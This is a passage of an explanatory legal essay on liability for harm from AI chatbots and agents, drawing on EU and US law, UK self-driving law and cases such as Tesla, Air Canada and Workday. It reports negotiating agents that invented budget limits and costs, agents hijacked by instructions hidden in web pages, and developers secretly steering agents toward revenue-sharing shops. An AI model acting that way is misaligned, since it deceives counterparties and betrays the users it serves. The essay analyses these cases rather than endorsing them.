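Under the old rules, a court judged a product as it was when the maker put it on the market. The new directive extends the maker's responsibility for as long as the product stays within its control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers keeps control of it, so the developer can be liable for a dangerous update or for failing to supply one that safety required. A business that substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control, then puts it on the market, becomes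 the manufacturer. A deployer that sells someone else's chatbot under its own name does too.

Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
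- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The maker can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was in the maker's control, although member states may limit this defence.

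A third party's contribution to an injury does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. If a defect in the heating agent helped cause the explosion, the neighbour could recover the full $1 million from the developer despite the homeowner's 60% share. But an injured user's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate their compensation.

The directive's limits resemble the American ones. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial loss. It does not treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Chatbot developers may try to rely on that case when a user follows bad medical advice, but they would have to explain why the claim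 concerns only the advice and not the software that generated it.

### When a user counts as a developer

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would create a national right to sue over harm from AI systems. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it has not become law. It would classify AI systems as products and count "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of their design. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for defects that are unreasonably dangerous under foreseeable use or misuse.

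A claimant who alleges careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". More kinds of harm are covered than in Europe, including financial and reputational injury, so someone who lost money because of another person's agent could sue. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

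The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, which includes ordinary users. A deployer would be liable as a developer if they substantially modified the system, or if they caused the harm by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function or intended use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Using the system as the developer intended would be neither a substantial modification nor misuse.

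These rules give the user more responsibility as the user does more. A hobbyist who retrains a model to give instructions for picking locks could be liable as its developer. Someone who asks an agent for a gym class has not changed or misused the agent. A court would have to dismiss that user from the case if the developer was also a defendant, was within the court's reach and could pay.

If both parties contributed, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole amount. Under a literal reading, the heating agent's developer might owe only $400,000, leaving the neighbour $600,000 short.

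Another provision could make even a blameless user liable. Under Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer can "stand in" for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer may then seek repayment from the developer, but an insolvent developer will have little to repay it with. The rule makes sense for a bank that buys a cheap system from a company it knows may disappear. But the definition of a deployer includes personal use, so someone who typed a single request could have to pay for a foreign developer's bad design. The senators probably did not intend this, and Congress could prevent it by limiting the rule to businesses.

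In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a much broader discussion draft that would also treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The draft would repeal Section 230 after two years, so developers could no longer rely on it.

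## How driving law moves blame from driver to manufacturer

The American bills would leave courts to decide, after an injury, whether the user did enough to share the blame. Driving law is more precise. The British Parliament has specified when the person in the driving seat stops being responsible for how the car drives and when they become responsible again.

### Who has to watch the road

Engineers usually describe automated cars using six levels published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry.

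| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions and asks a person to take over when necessary | The car, but a person must be ready to take over |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | The car |
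| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | The car |

The biggest change for the driver comes between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver still has to supervise it the whole time. In a level 3 car, the driver can look away until the car alerts them to take over. The levels are only engineering terms, though, and don't determine who is liable for a crash.

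### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

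Angulo and Benavides's family settled a separate case against McGee and took Tesla to trial in the federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it allowed McGee to use it on that road, did too little to make him pay attention, and did not brake for a vehicle outside the car's lane. After the verdict, according to DW, one of their lawyers said that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" overstated what the car could do.

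In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). The victims cannot collect that share, about $86 million, from Tesla, whatever McGee paid them in the settlement. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the total it owed to $243 million.

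A driver who sued over a similar crash would probably recover much less. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing under most states' comparative fault rules.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

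*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla's appeal. It argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several more, none of which was standard in 2019. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and might be hit from behind. That risk is a serious objection to the plaintiffs' argument about braking, but not to their other two arguments. By 2019 General Motors was selling a car whose driver-assistance system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. This shows that a safer alternative was possible, although one manufacturer's design is not an industry standard.

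Tesla's better argument is that none of these features would have stopped a man who was pressing the accelerator. A jury could reasonably answer that McGee would have left the phone on the floor if he had known nothing else was steering.

The driver's share of the fault may also reduce the punitive damages. Tesla says that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages that remain after subtracting McGee's share, which would make the cap about $128 million. Without that subtraction, the cap would be three times the full $129 million, or $387 million, well above what the jury awarded. If Tesla is right, each percentage point of fault that a jury assigns to a driver can reduce the manufacturer's punitive damages as well as its compensatory damages.

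### The British line

British statutes define self-driving without using the SAE levels. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government may authorise a car that can do this safely and legally, and must specify where and in what circumstances. The same car could therefore count as self-driving on a motorway but not on village roads.

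Under the Act, the user-in-charge is a person who is in the car and able to take control but is not controlling it. While the self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it runs a red light. The immunity doesn't cover a user who is drunk or unlicensed, fails to pay a toll, or leaves the car parked illegally. A user who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions loses the immunity. It is also an offence to turn on the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

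McGee would not have had this protection, because Autopilot required him to watch the road.

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances. After a traffic offence, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The company commits an offence if it withholds information that investigators formally demand or gives them false answers. Parliament has replaced the driver's criminal liability with regulation of the company, so the company is not guilty of careless driving in the user's place. For cars with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

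Compensation, by contrast, comes from the insurer under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* when a self-driving car causes an accident. The injured person does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The person in the driving seat can claim too, unless the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car drive itself when that was not appropriate.

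Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist whose injuries are worth £200,000, and the cyclist was 10% to blame. The insurer pays £180,000. It can then try to recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer, but it needs legal grounds, such as a defect in the car. If it cannot prove them, it bears the cost and will probably pass it on to car owners through their premiums. The 2018 Act therefore spares the cyclist a difficult product liability case, but it doesn't guarantee that the manufacturer pays.

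Owners also have to install safety-critical software updates. If a crash happens because an owner knowingly ignored one, the insurer can refuse to cover the owner's own injuries. It must still compensate an injured cyclist, but it may be able to recover that money from the owner.

Much of this system is not yet in use. The insurer's duty has been in force since April 2021, but only for cars the government has officially recognised as able to drive themselves. The government cannot authorise any car under the 2024 Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that these principles were still a draft in July and open for consultation until 9 September. The rules on permits for driverless taxis and buses mostly came into force on 15 May 2026. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027.

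The immunity applies only in an authorised car, so it does not appear to have protected anyone so far. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* found that companies were testing driverless cars in London but no driverless passenger service had launched in Europe.

From 7 January 2027, companies may use terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market a vehicle in Britain only if the government has recognised it as self-driving. "Autopilot" is not one of the restricted terms, but the 2024 Act also makes it an offence to mislead customers into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself. The aim is to prevent the kind of misunderstanding that the plaintiffs in Miami blamed on Autopilot's name.

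### Taking back control

If a self-driving car reaches the end of the motorway or drives into fog it cannot handle, it can issue a transition demand for the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The user's immunity for how the car drives ends when that period does, even if they have not touched the wheel.

The 2024 Act does not say how many seconds the user should get, only that the period must be long enough for them to prepare and take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels roughly 800 metres in 26 seconds. Drivers may react faster in an emergency, but someone who grabs the wheel quickly may still not understand what is happening on the road.

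The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator with little real control can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, suddenly had to work out in the dark what was wrong. They made serious mistakes, which many accounts of the crash focused on. Elish argues that such accounts neglect how automation had left the pilots unprepared to take over.

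Case studies like this show how an operator can end up with too much of the blame, but not how often it happens, and they can be ambiguous. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Vasquez deserved some of the blame because she had failed to do her job. The case supports Elish's argument mainly because the criminal law punished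 only Vasquez, although Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

McGee's case fits the idea less well because he was pressing the accelerator himself. The jury also rejected Tesla's claim that he was entirely to blame.

The 2024 Act does much to prevent moral crumple zones. The car must keep driving safely during the transition period, and the government must set requirements meant to ensure that the car also responds safely if nobody takes over. If the car breaks those requirements and causes an offence, the user keeps the immunity. Someone who takes the wheel just before an unavoidable collision is also protected if the car caused the situation and they then drove as well as a careful, competent driver could have in the circumstances.

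The weaker point is proof, because a user who claims immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the transition period had not expired. The best evidence is likely to be in the car's records, which the company may control. The two sides in the Miami trial argued over how Tesla had handled the data from McGee's car, although according to Tesla's motion, the judge rejected the claim that it had destroyed evidence in bad faith. The government can require British companies to collect and share such data, but the immunity will protect users much less if those rules are weak.

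The Act also does not help drivers of level 2 cars. They get no transition demand or extra seconds to take over, so they have to notice for themselves when the car is about to make a mistake.

### Grading AI agents

The European think tank Interface and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute want to apply similar ideas to AI agents. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels, based on how broad an agent's tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and which outside tools the agent can use. At the lowest levels, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable. At level 5, it decides and acts with very little human involvement, and more of the liability moves to the developer.

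This would help courts judge what care they can reasonably expect from each party. It could also encourage developers to build better controls, such as approval for payments, although they might add approvals mainly to keep the blame on users. However, the proposal is unclear about where blame begins to move. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text, users remain in charge up to level 3 and liability shifts at levels 4 and 5. This leaves open whether the developer would share the blame if a level 3 agent wiped a client's database.

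The main test in the British statutes is whether anyone needs to monitor the car, though Interface describes the statutes as using levels of autonomy. The answer is fairly clear because the government tests and approves the car before anyone relies on it. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no such approval system, and that users therefore need to take more care in choosing an agent.

Driving is also much narrower than the work people give to agents. A car has to follow traffic law, and courts have long experience of deciding what a careful driver would do, but they have no comparable standard for taking care when booking a gym class. An authorisation can limit a car to dry motorways in daylight, while an agent with a browser might move from a booking page to someone's bank account within a minute. A car in trouble can usually slow down and stop, but an agent that stops halfway through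 moving a company's records to a new system may do more damage than one that carries on.

An agent's autonomy can also change from one action to the next, as it did with Andrew Bird's gym agent. If a court assigned the whole agent one level of autonomy, it could treat Bird as a supervisor because he approved the email, or as a passenger because he had no say in the cancellation. It would do better to ask how much control he had over the action that caused the harm.

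Grades would work best for agents with narrow, predictable jobs. A travel company could offer an agent that books only refundable tickets under £300 from a fixed list of airlines, and accept responsibility for its mistakes within those limits. That would resemble a car authorised for certain roads. A general-purpose agent with access to someone's email, files and bank account has no such limits.

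The rules on transition demands may be easier to apply to AI agents. Interface suggests that an agent's request for approval could return responsibility to the user, as a transition demand does to a driver. By the standards of the 2024 Act, this would be fair only if the user was likely to notice the request, had time to understand it, and could ignore it without causing harm. An agent that asks at 3 a.m. for permission to delete 4,000 files and treats silence as consent would not meet these standards.

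Interface also warns that people might use highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expect the developer to pay for any damage. British driving law deals with a similar problem by making people responsible for the decision to let the car drive. The user-in-charge does not have to watch the road, but should not set off with obviously faulty brakes. Similarly, someone who leaves an agent running all weekend with their bank password may have no control over any particular payment, but they chose to share the password.

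## Why agency law tends to keep blame with whoever deployed the agent

A person who gives an AI agent a bank password is delegating, and courts have dealt with delegation for centuries. Agency law starts from the idea that people remain responsible for the jobs they hand to others. If courts apply the same idea to AI, the blame will usually stay with the user or deployer who put the agent to work, even if they did nothing after the first instruction.

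### How one person's act binds another

Suppose a restaurant owner employs a manager. The manager has actual authority to do whatever he can reasonably believe the owner wants him to do. If the owner tells him to keep the kitchen stocked and he orders flour, she owes the supplier for it.

Apparent authority depends on what the owner has led outsiders to believe. She may have told the manager privately never to spend more than $500, but a supplier who has filled his orders for years doesn't know about the limit. If the manager orders a $2,000 oven, she has to pay the supplier, though she may be able to recover the money from the manager.

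Scope of employment determines when an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. If a restaurant's driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery, the restaurant is liable, however carefully the owner chose him. It would probably not be liable if he hit the cyclist on a Sunday while using the van to move a friend's sofa.

Ratification is approval after the fact. For example, a manager buys an espresso machine without any authority, and the owner learns what it cost but uses it for a month anyway. The law then treats the owner as if she had authorised the purchase from the start, so she can't keep the machine and refuse to pay for it.

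Each of these has a rough equivalent in AI. A prompt resembles the owner's instructions, and a chatbot on a company's website resembles the manager the supplier has learned to trust. A user who discovers that an agent booked the wrong hotel but stays there anyway has more or less ratified the booking. Andrew Bird instead rejected his agent's action when he told it to restore the stranger's place in the gym queue.

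### Why software is not legally an agent

Agency law applies to AI systems only by analogy, because an agent in law has to be a person or a company. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* takes four requirements from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law: the principal must show that they want the agent to act, the agent must act on the principal's behalf, the agent must be subject to the principal's control, and the agent must agree or perform the service. Software cannot agree to anything in the legal sense. Under the Restatement's commentary, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly.

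Whether a court calls an AI system an agent or a tool makes little difference for contracts, since the user has to pay either way, but it matters much more when the system causes harm. Suppose a landlord's AI agent turns off the heating in an empty flat in January, and a burst pipe floods the neighbour. If the court treats the agent like an employee, the landlord is liable for its mistake even without having been careless. If the court treats it as a tool, the neighbour has to show that the landlord was careless or that the product was defective.

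Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two ways the landlord might have been careless. Negligent selection is choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision is failing to monitor it properly. They suggest that when an AI agent passes part of its work to other agents, its user is more likely to face a claim for negligent supervision than for negligent selection.

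Vicarious liability also has an exception for independent contractors. A householder who hires a plumbing firm isn't normally liable if the plumber floods the flat below, because the firm decides how to do the work. Gabison and Xian assume for their analysis that the principal has enough control to be vicariously liable. This is a large assumption for an ordinary user, who sets a goal for an agent running on a developer's computers and has little say in how it works. Such a user looks more like the plumber's customer than the driver's employer, so agency law gives a stronger reason for making users honour an agent's purchases than for making them pay for all the damage it does.

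An AI agent also can't share the cost of a mistake the way a human agent can. A careless driver is personally liable to the cyclist he hits, and a manager who ignores a spending limit may have to repay his employer. An AI agent has no money, so a user who wants to recover a loss has to pursue the developer, whose terms of service may limit the claim.

### Contracts that nobody reads

American contract law dealt with automated purchases long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of West Virginia's version (West Virginia Legislature, *Automated transaction*). A person can also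 make a contract with a program, for example by ordering a book from a website.

Despite the name, an electronic agent under the Act is a tool of the person using it. The Act's drafters had programs with fixed instructions in mind. But they foresaw software that could learn from experience and act autonomously, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The Act gives less protection to a user whose agent makes a mistake. It lets a person undo some errors they make while dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 40 chairs instead of 4 on a website that gives no chance to correct the number. The person must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the chairs. But the rule doesn't apply if the buyer's own AI agent orders 40 chairs, because the buyer made no error in dealing with the shop's program.

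Section 14 also leaves the terms of an automated contract, and the effect of most mistakes, to ordinary contract law. Under that law, the outcome often depends on what the parties knew, which is an awkward test when neither party was watching the transaction.

### The programmer's knowledge

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's system off from outside market prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed funds, buying ether for them at the best price available. B2C2 was offering that price, about 10 bitcoin per ether, which was roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, but Quoine reversed the trades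 the next day.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. A seller who knows that a buyer has made a fundamental mistake about the terms usually cannot hold the buyer to the contract. But B2C2 had traded through a program, which had no knowledge of its own, and no human at the company had seen the trades as they happened. Four of the five judges held that the programmer's knowledge counted, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. These four ruled for B2C2 because they accepted that he had not meant to exploit anyone's mistake, and because they thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

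Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades at the time. Any such trader would have realised that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach made sense for a program that always did the same thing in the same circumstances and whose programmer was a director of the company using it. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a laptop. The agent finds a $1,500 model listed at $15, records that the price is probably a typing error, and orders five. A human buyer who noticed the error could not enforce the sale, but under *Quoine* a court would ask what the programmer knew. The developer's engineers had never heard of the shop, and the user only typed a request, so neither knew about the error. The user might therefore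 keep a bargain they could not have kept if they had noticed the error while shopping themselves. Lord Mance's approach avoids this result because it doesn't depend on who programmed the agent.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

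In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had also not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

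Air Canada would have had trouble with its argument even if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are usually liable when their customer service staff carelessly give wrong information. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, caution that this was a straightforward consumer dispute and that the decision doesn't bind American courts. Moffatt also had no reason to care who had built the chatbot, because a customer could sue the company whose name was on the website. The airline might then have had a contractual claim against its supplier.

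### *Mobley v. Workday*

Job applicants are often in the opposite position, because the employer that advertised the job may know less about the screening than the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through a platform run by Workday, a business software company, and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

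Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, and the federal discrimination laws mainly apply to employers. But those laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' own criteria. On this theory the agent is Workday, so Lin did not have to treat software as a person.

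Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin observed that if the vendor was not liable as their agent, it seemed that nobody would be. She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims that the tools disproportionately harmed certain groups proceed.

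An agent is supposed to act under its principal's control, yet Lin thought it worth holding Workday liable partly because its customers did not appear to control it tightly. Chang answers that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, even if it seldom uses that right. Employers can audit the results, reconfigure or disable a feature, override a decision, or end the contract. The right to end a contract doesn't by itself show agency, since a restaurant can cancel its electricity supply without being the power company's principal. The power to override individual rejections is better evidence, at least where recruiters can see which applicants the software rejected.

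Chang distinguishes Workday from a company that supplies a database without scoring anyone. The distinction seems sensible, but many products fall between the two. A recruiter might write the criteria, have a model rank 800 applicants and read only the top 20. The other 780 then have no realistic chance, even though the software has rejected nobody.

Lin's ruling lets applicants sue the developer as well as the employers, who still cannot avoid liability by delegating their hiring. This can be especially useful to applicants when one developer's software screens candidates for thousands of employers. The ruling depends on statutes that specifically mention agents, so it wouldn't help a developer's other victims, such as a neighbour with a flooded flat.

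In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, as well as a claim that the software penalised signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday said its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

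More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. She has not found that the software discriminated or that Workday was anyone's agent.

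Workday's argument about individual employers is serious because it follows from the theory under which the company could be a defendant. If delegation makes a vendor an agent, then what each employer delegated matters.

### The dispute over the agency analogy

Scholars mostly agree that a person should answer for what an AI system does, but they disagree about how useful agency law is for deciding who that person is and what they owe.

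Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many laws apply only to people with a particular intention. AI systems don't have intentions as humans do, so a business might escape such a law by having software do the work. If a car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a car has had one owner when it has had four, a fraud claim might fail because nobody at the dealership meant to deceive anyone. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to the people and companies behind the system, for example by asking whether a reasonable dealer would have let a chatbot make such claims unchecked. They think a business should owe no less care when it replaces a human with a program.

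Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to describe what AI systems do as intentional. They point out that courts already infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI system's act as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a person, without recognising the system as a legal person. They see greater autonomy as a reason to hold the principal responsible, because someone who tells an agent to "negotiate the best available terms" has chosen to delegate the decisions and should accept the results.

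They support this with two experiments. In one, a coding agent had to build a server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. Across 50 trials, it changed its methods but never its goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, and along the way they invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. Principals are generally bound by an agent's misrepresentations within the scope of its authority, so a company whose agent bluffs like this could be responsible.

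The negotiation experiment is useful evidence that a business should expect some dishonesty if it sends an AI agent to bargain. The argument about who should bear the risk is weaker for ordinary users. Gervais and Nay say that principals are often better placed than the other side to understand the systems they deploy. This is true of an airline facing a passenger, but it may be false of a pensioner whose shopping agent deals with a large retailer, which may see thousands of such agents a day and know their weaknesses far better than he does.

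The agency analogy may also make users more responsible for AI agents than for human ones. A driver who goes off to move a sofa for his own purposes is acting outside the scope of his employment. An AI agent has no off-duty time, so a court could regard nearly everything it does as part of its task. The main exception would be an agent that someone else has hijacked, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. A seller who planted those instructions could not reasonably claim to have relied on the agent's authority, though an innocent seller might.

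Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think courts should not apply agency law directly to software. They use it to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as agents that exceed their authority or act against the principal's interests. Some solutions already exist in application programming interfaces, the channels through which programs send each other requests. A hotel's interface can reject any booking an agent makes without a valid card and a confirmed price. But this protection depends on the quality of the other company's software, and the gym's booking system accepted a cancellation it should have refused.

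Desai and Riedl also find that work on alignment has paid little attention to the duty of loyalty and to conflicts of interest. They think developers should train agents with both in mind and have agents explain their plans before acting. If an agent told its user that it was about to book a hotel because the hotel paid the developer a commission, the user could choose a different hotel.

The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* casts doubt on whether an AI system can be loyal in the way the law expects. A human agent normally owes undivided loyalty to one principal. An AI system follows rules from the user, the company that trained it, the company that hosts it and the company that built the product, and the developer's instructions can override the user's. Making it loyal to the user alone would not solve this, because it would then help with fraud or violence on request.

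An AI agent cannot be loyal only to its user, as critics point out, but this is mostly a problem between the user and the companies behind the agent. A shop that has delivered 40 chairs to a buyer's agent can bill the buyer without knowing how loyal the agent was. Human agents have divided obligations too. A lawyer must refuse to lie to a judge even when the lie would help the client, and the client can normally find out about that rule. Divided loyalty is a more serious problem when the agent serves an interest that the user doesn't know about.

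### When the developer should count as the principal

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest good kettle. The developer has secretly instructed the agent to prefer shops that share their revenue, so the agent buys a $34 kettle when an equally good one is available for $28. The law professor Christina Lee calls developers who secretly influence an agent like this "shadow principals", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that they don't fit agency law's existing categories, so courts lack a clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. She would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover them.

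Treating the developer as the only principal would give an odd result here. The user wanted a kettle, received one and should pay the shop. But the developer steered the purchase for its own benefit, so it should be liable to the user for at least the extra $6. A court could hold the developer liable under existing law if it regarded the developer as the user's agent, since an agent who takes a secret commission normally has to hand it over. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes an imaginary literary agency that uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers. The agency would be the author's legal agent and would be fully responsible for what its software did.

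Many developers will say in their terms of service that they are nobody's agent. Chang notes that this label doesn't settle the matter if the facts show an agency relationship. The terms may still narrow the developer's duties, because a principal can consent to a conflict of interest. A court should be reluctant to find consent in a paragraph the user never read, especially if it doesn't mention the commission.

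Hidden instructions should not always make a developer responsible for what its agent does. Most developers instruct their models to refuse certain requests, and a developer that stops its agent from buying stolen goods does not become the buyer in the agent's other purchases. If it did, developers would have a reason to remove their safeguards. Responsibility should depend on whether the instruction affected the act in dispute and whose interests it served.

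The control a developer keeps over an agent after release matters for similar reasons. If a developer updates an agent overnight and it starts placing every order twice, the user has made no new decision and could not have prevented the duplicates. The developer could have tested the update and may be able to stop the agent for everyone at once. Shops that filled the orders in good faith could still have a claim against the users, but the developer should bear the final cost. A developer of open-source software that runs on a user's own computer may be unable to change or stop it once it is installed. That developer might be liable for a defect, but treating it as the principal would be hard to justify.

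Profit alone is weak evidence that an agent acts for its developer. A developer that charges $20 a month earns the same whichever kettle a user's agent buys, and even a card company that takes a percentage of the price doesn't become the buyer by doing so. A payment that depends on the agent's choice is stronger evidence because it gives the developer a reason to influence that choice, and a developer that also controls the agent's instructions has a way to do it.

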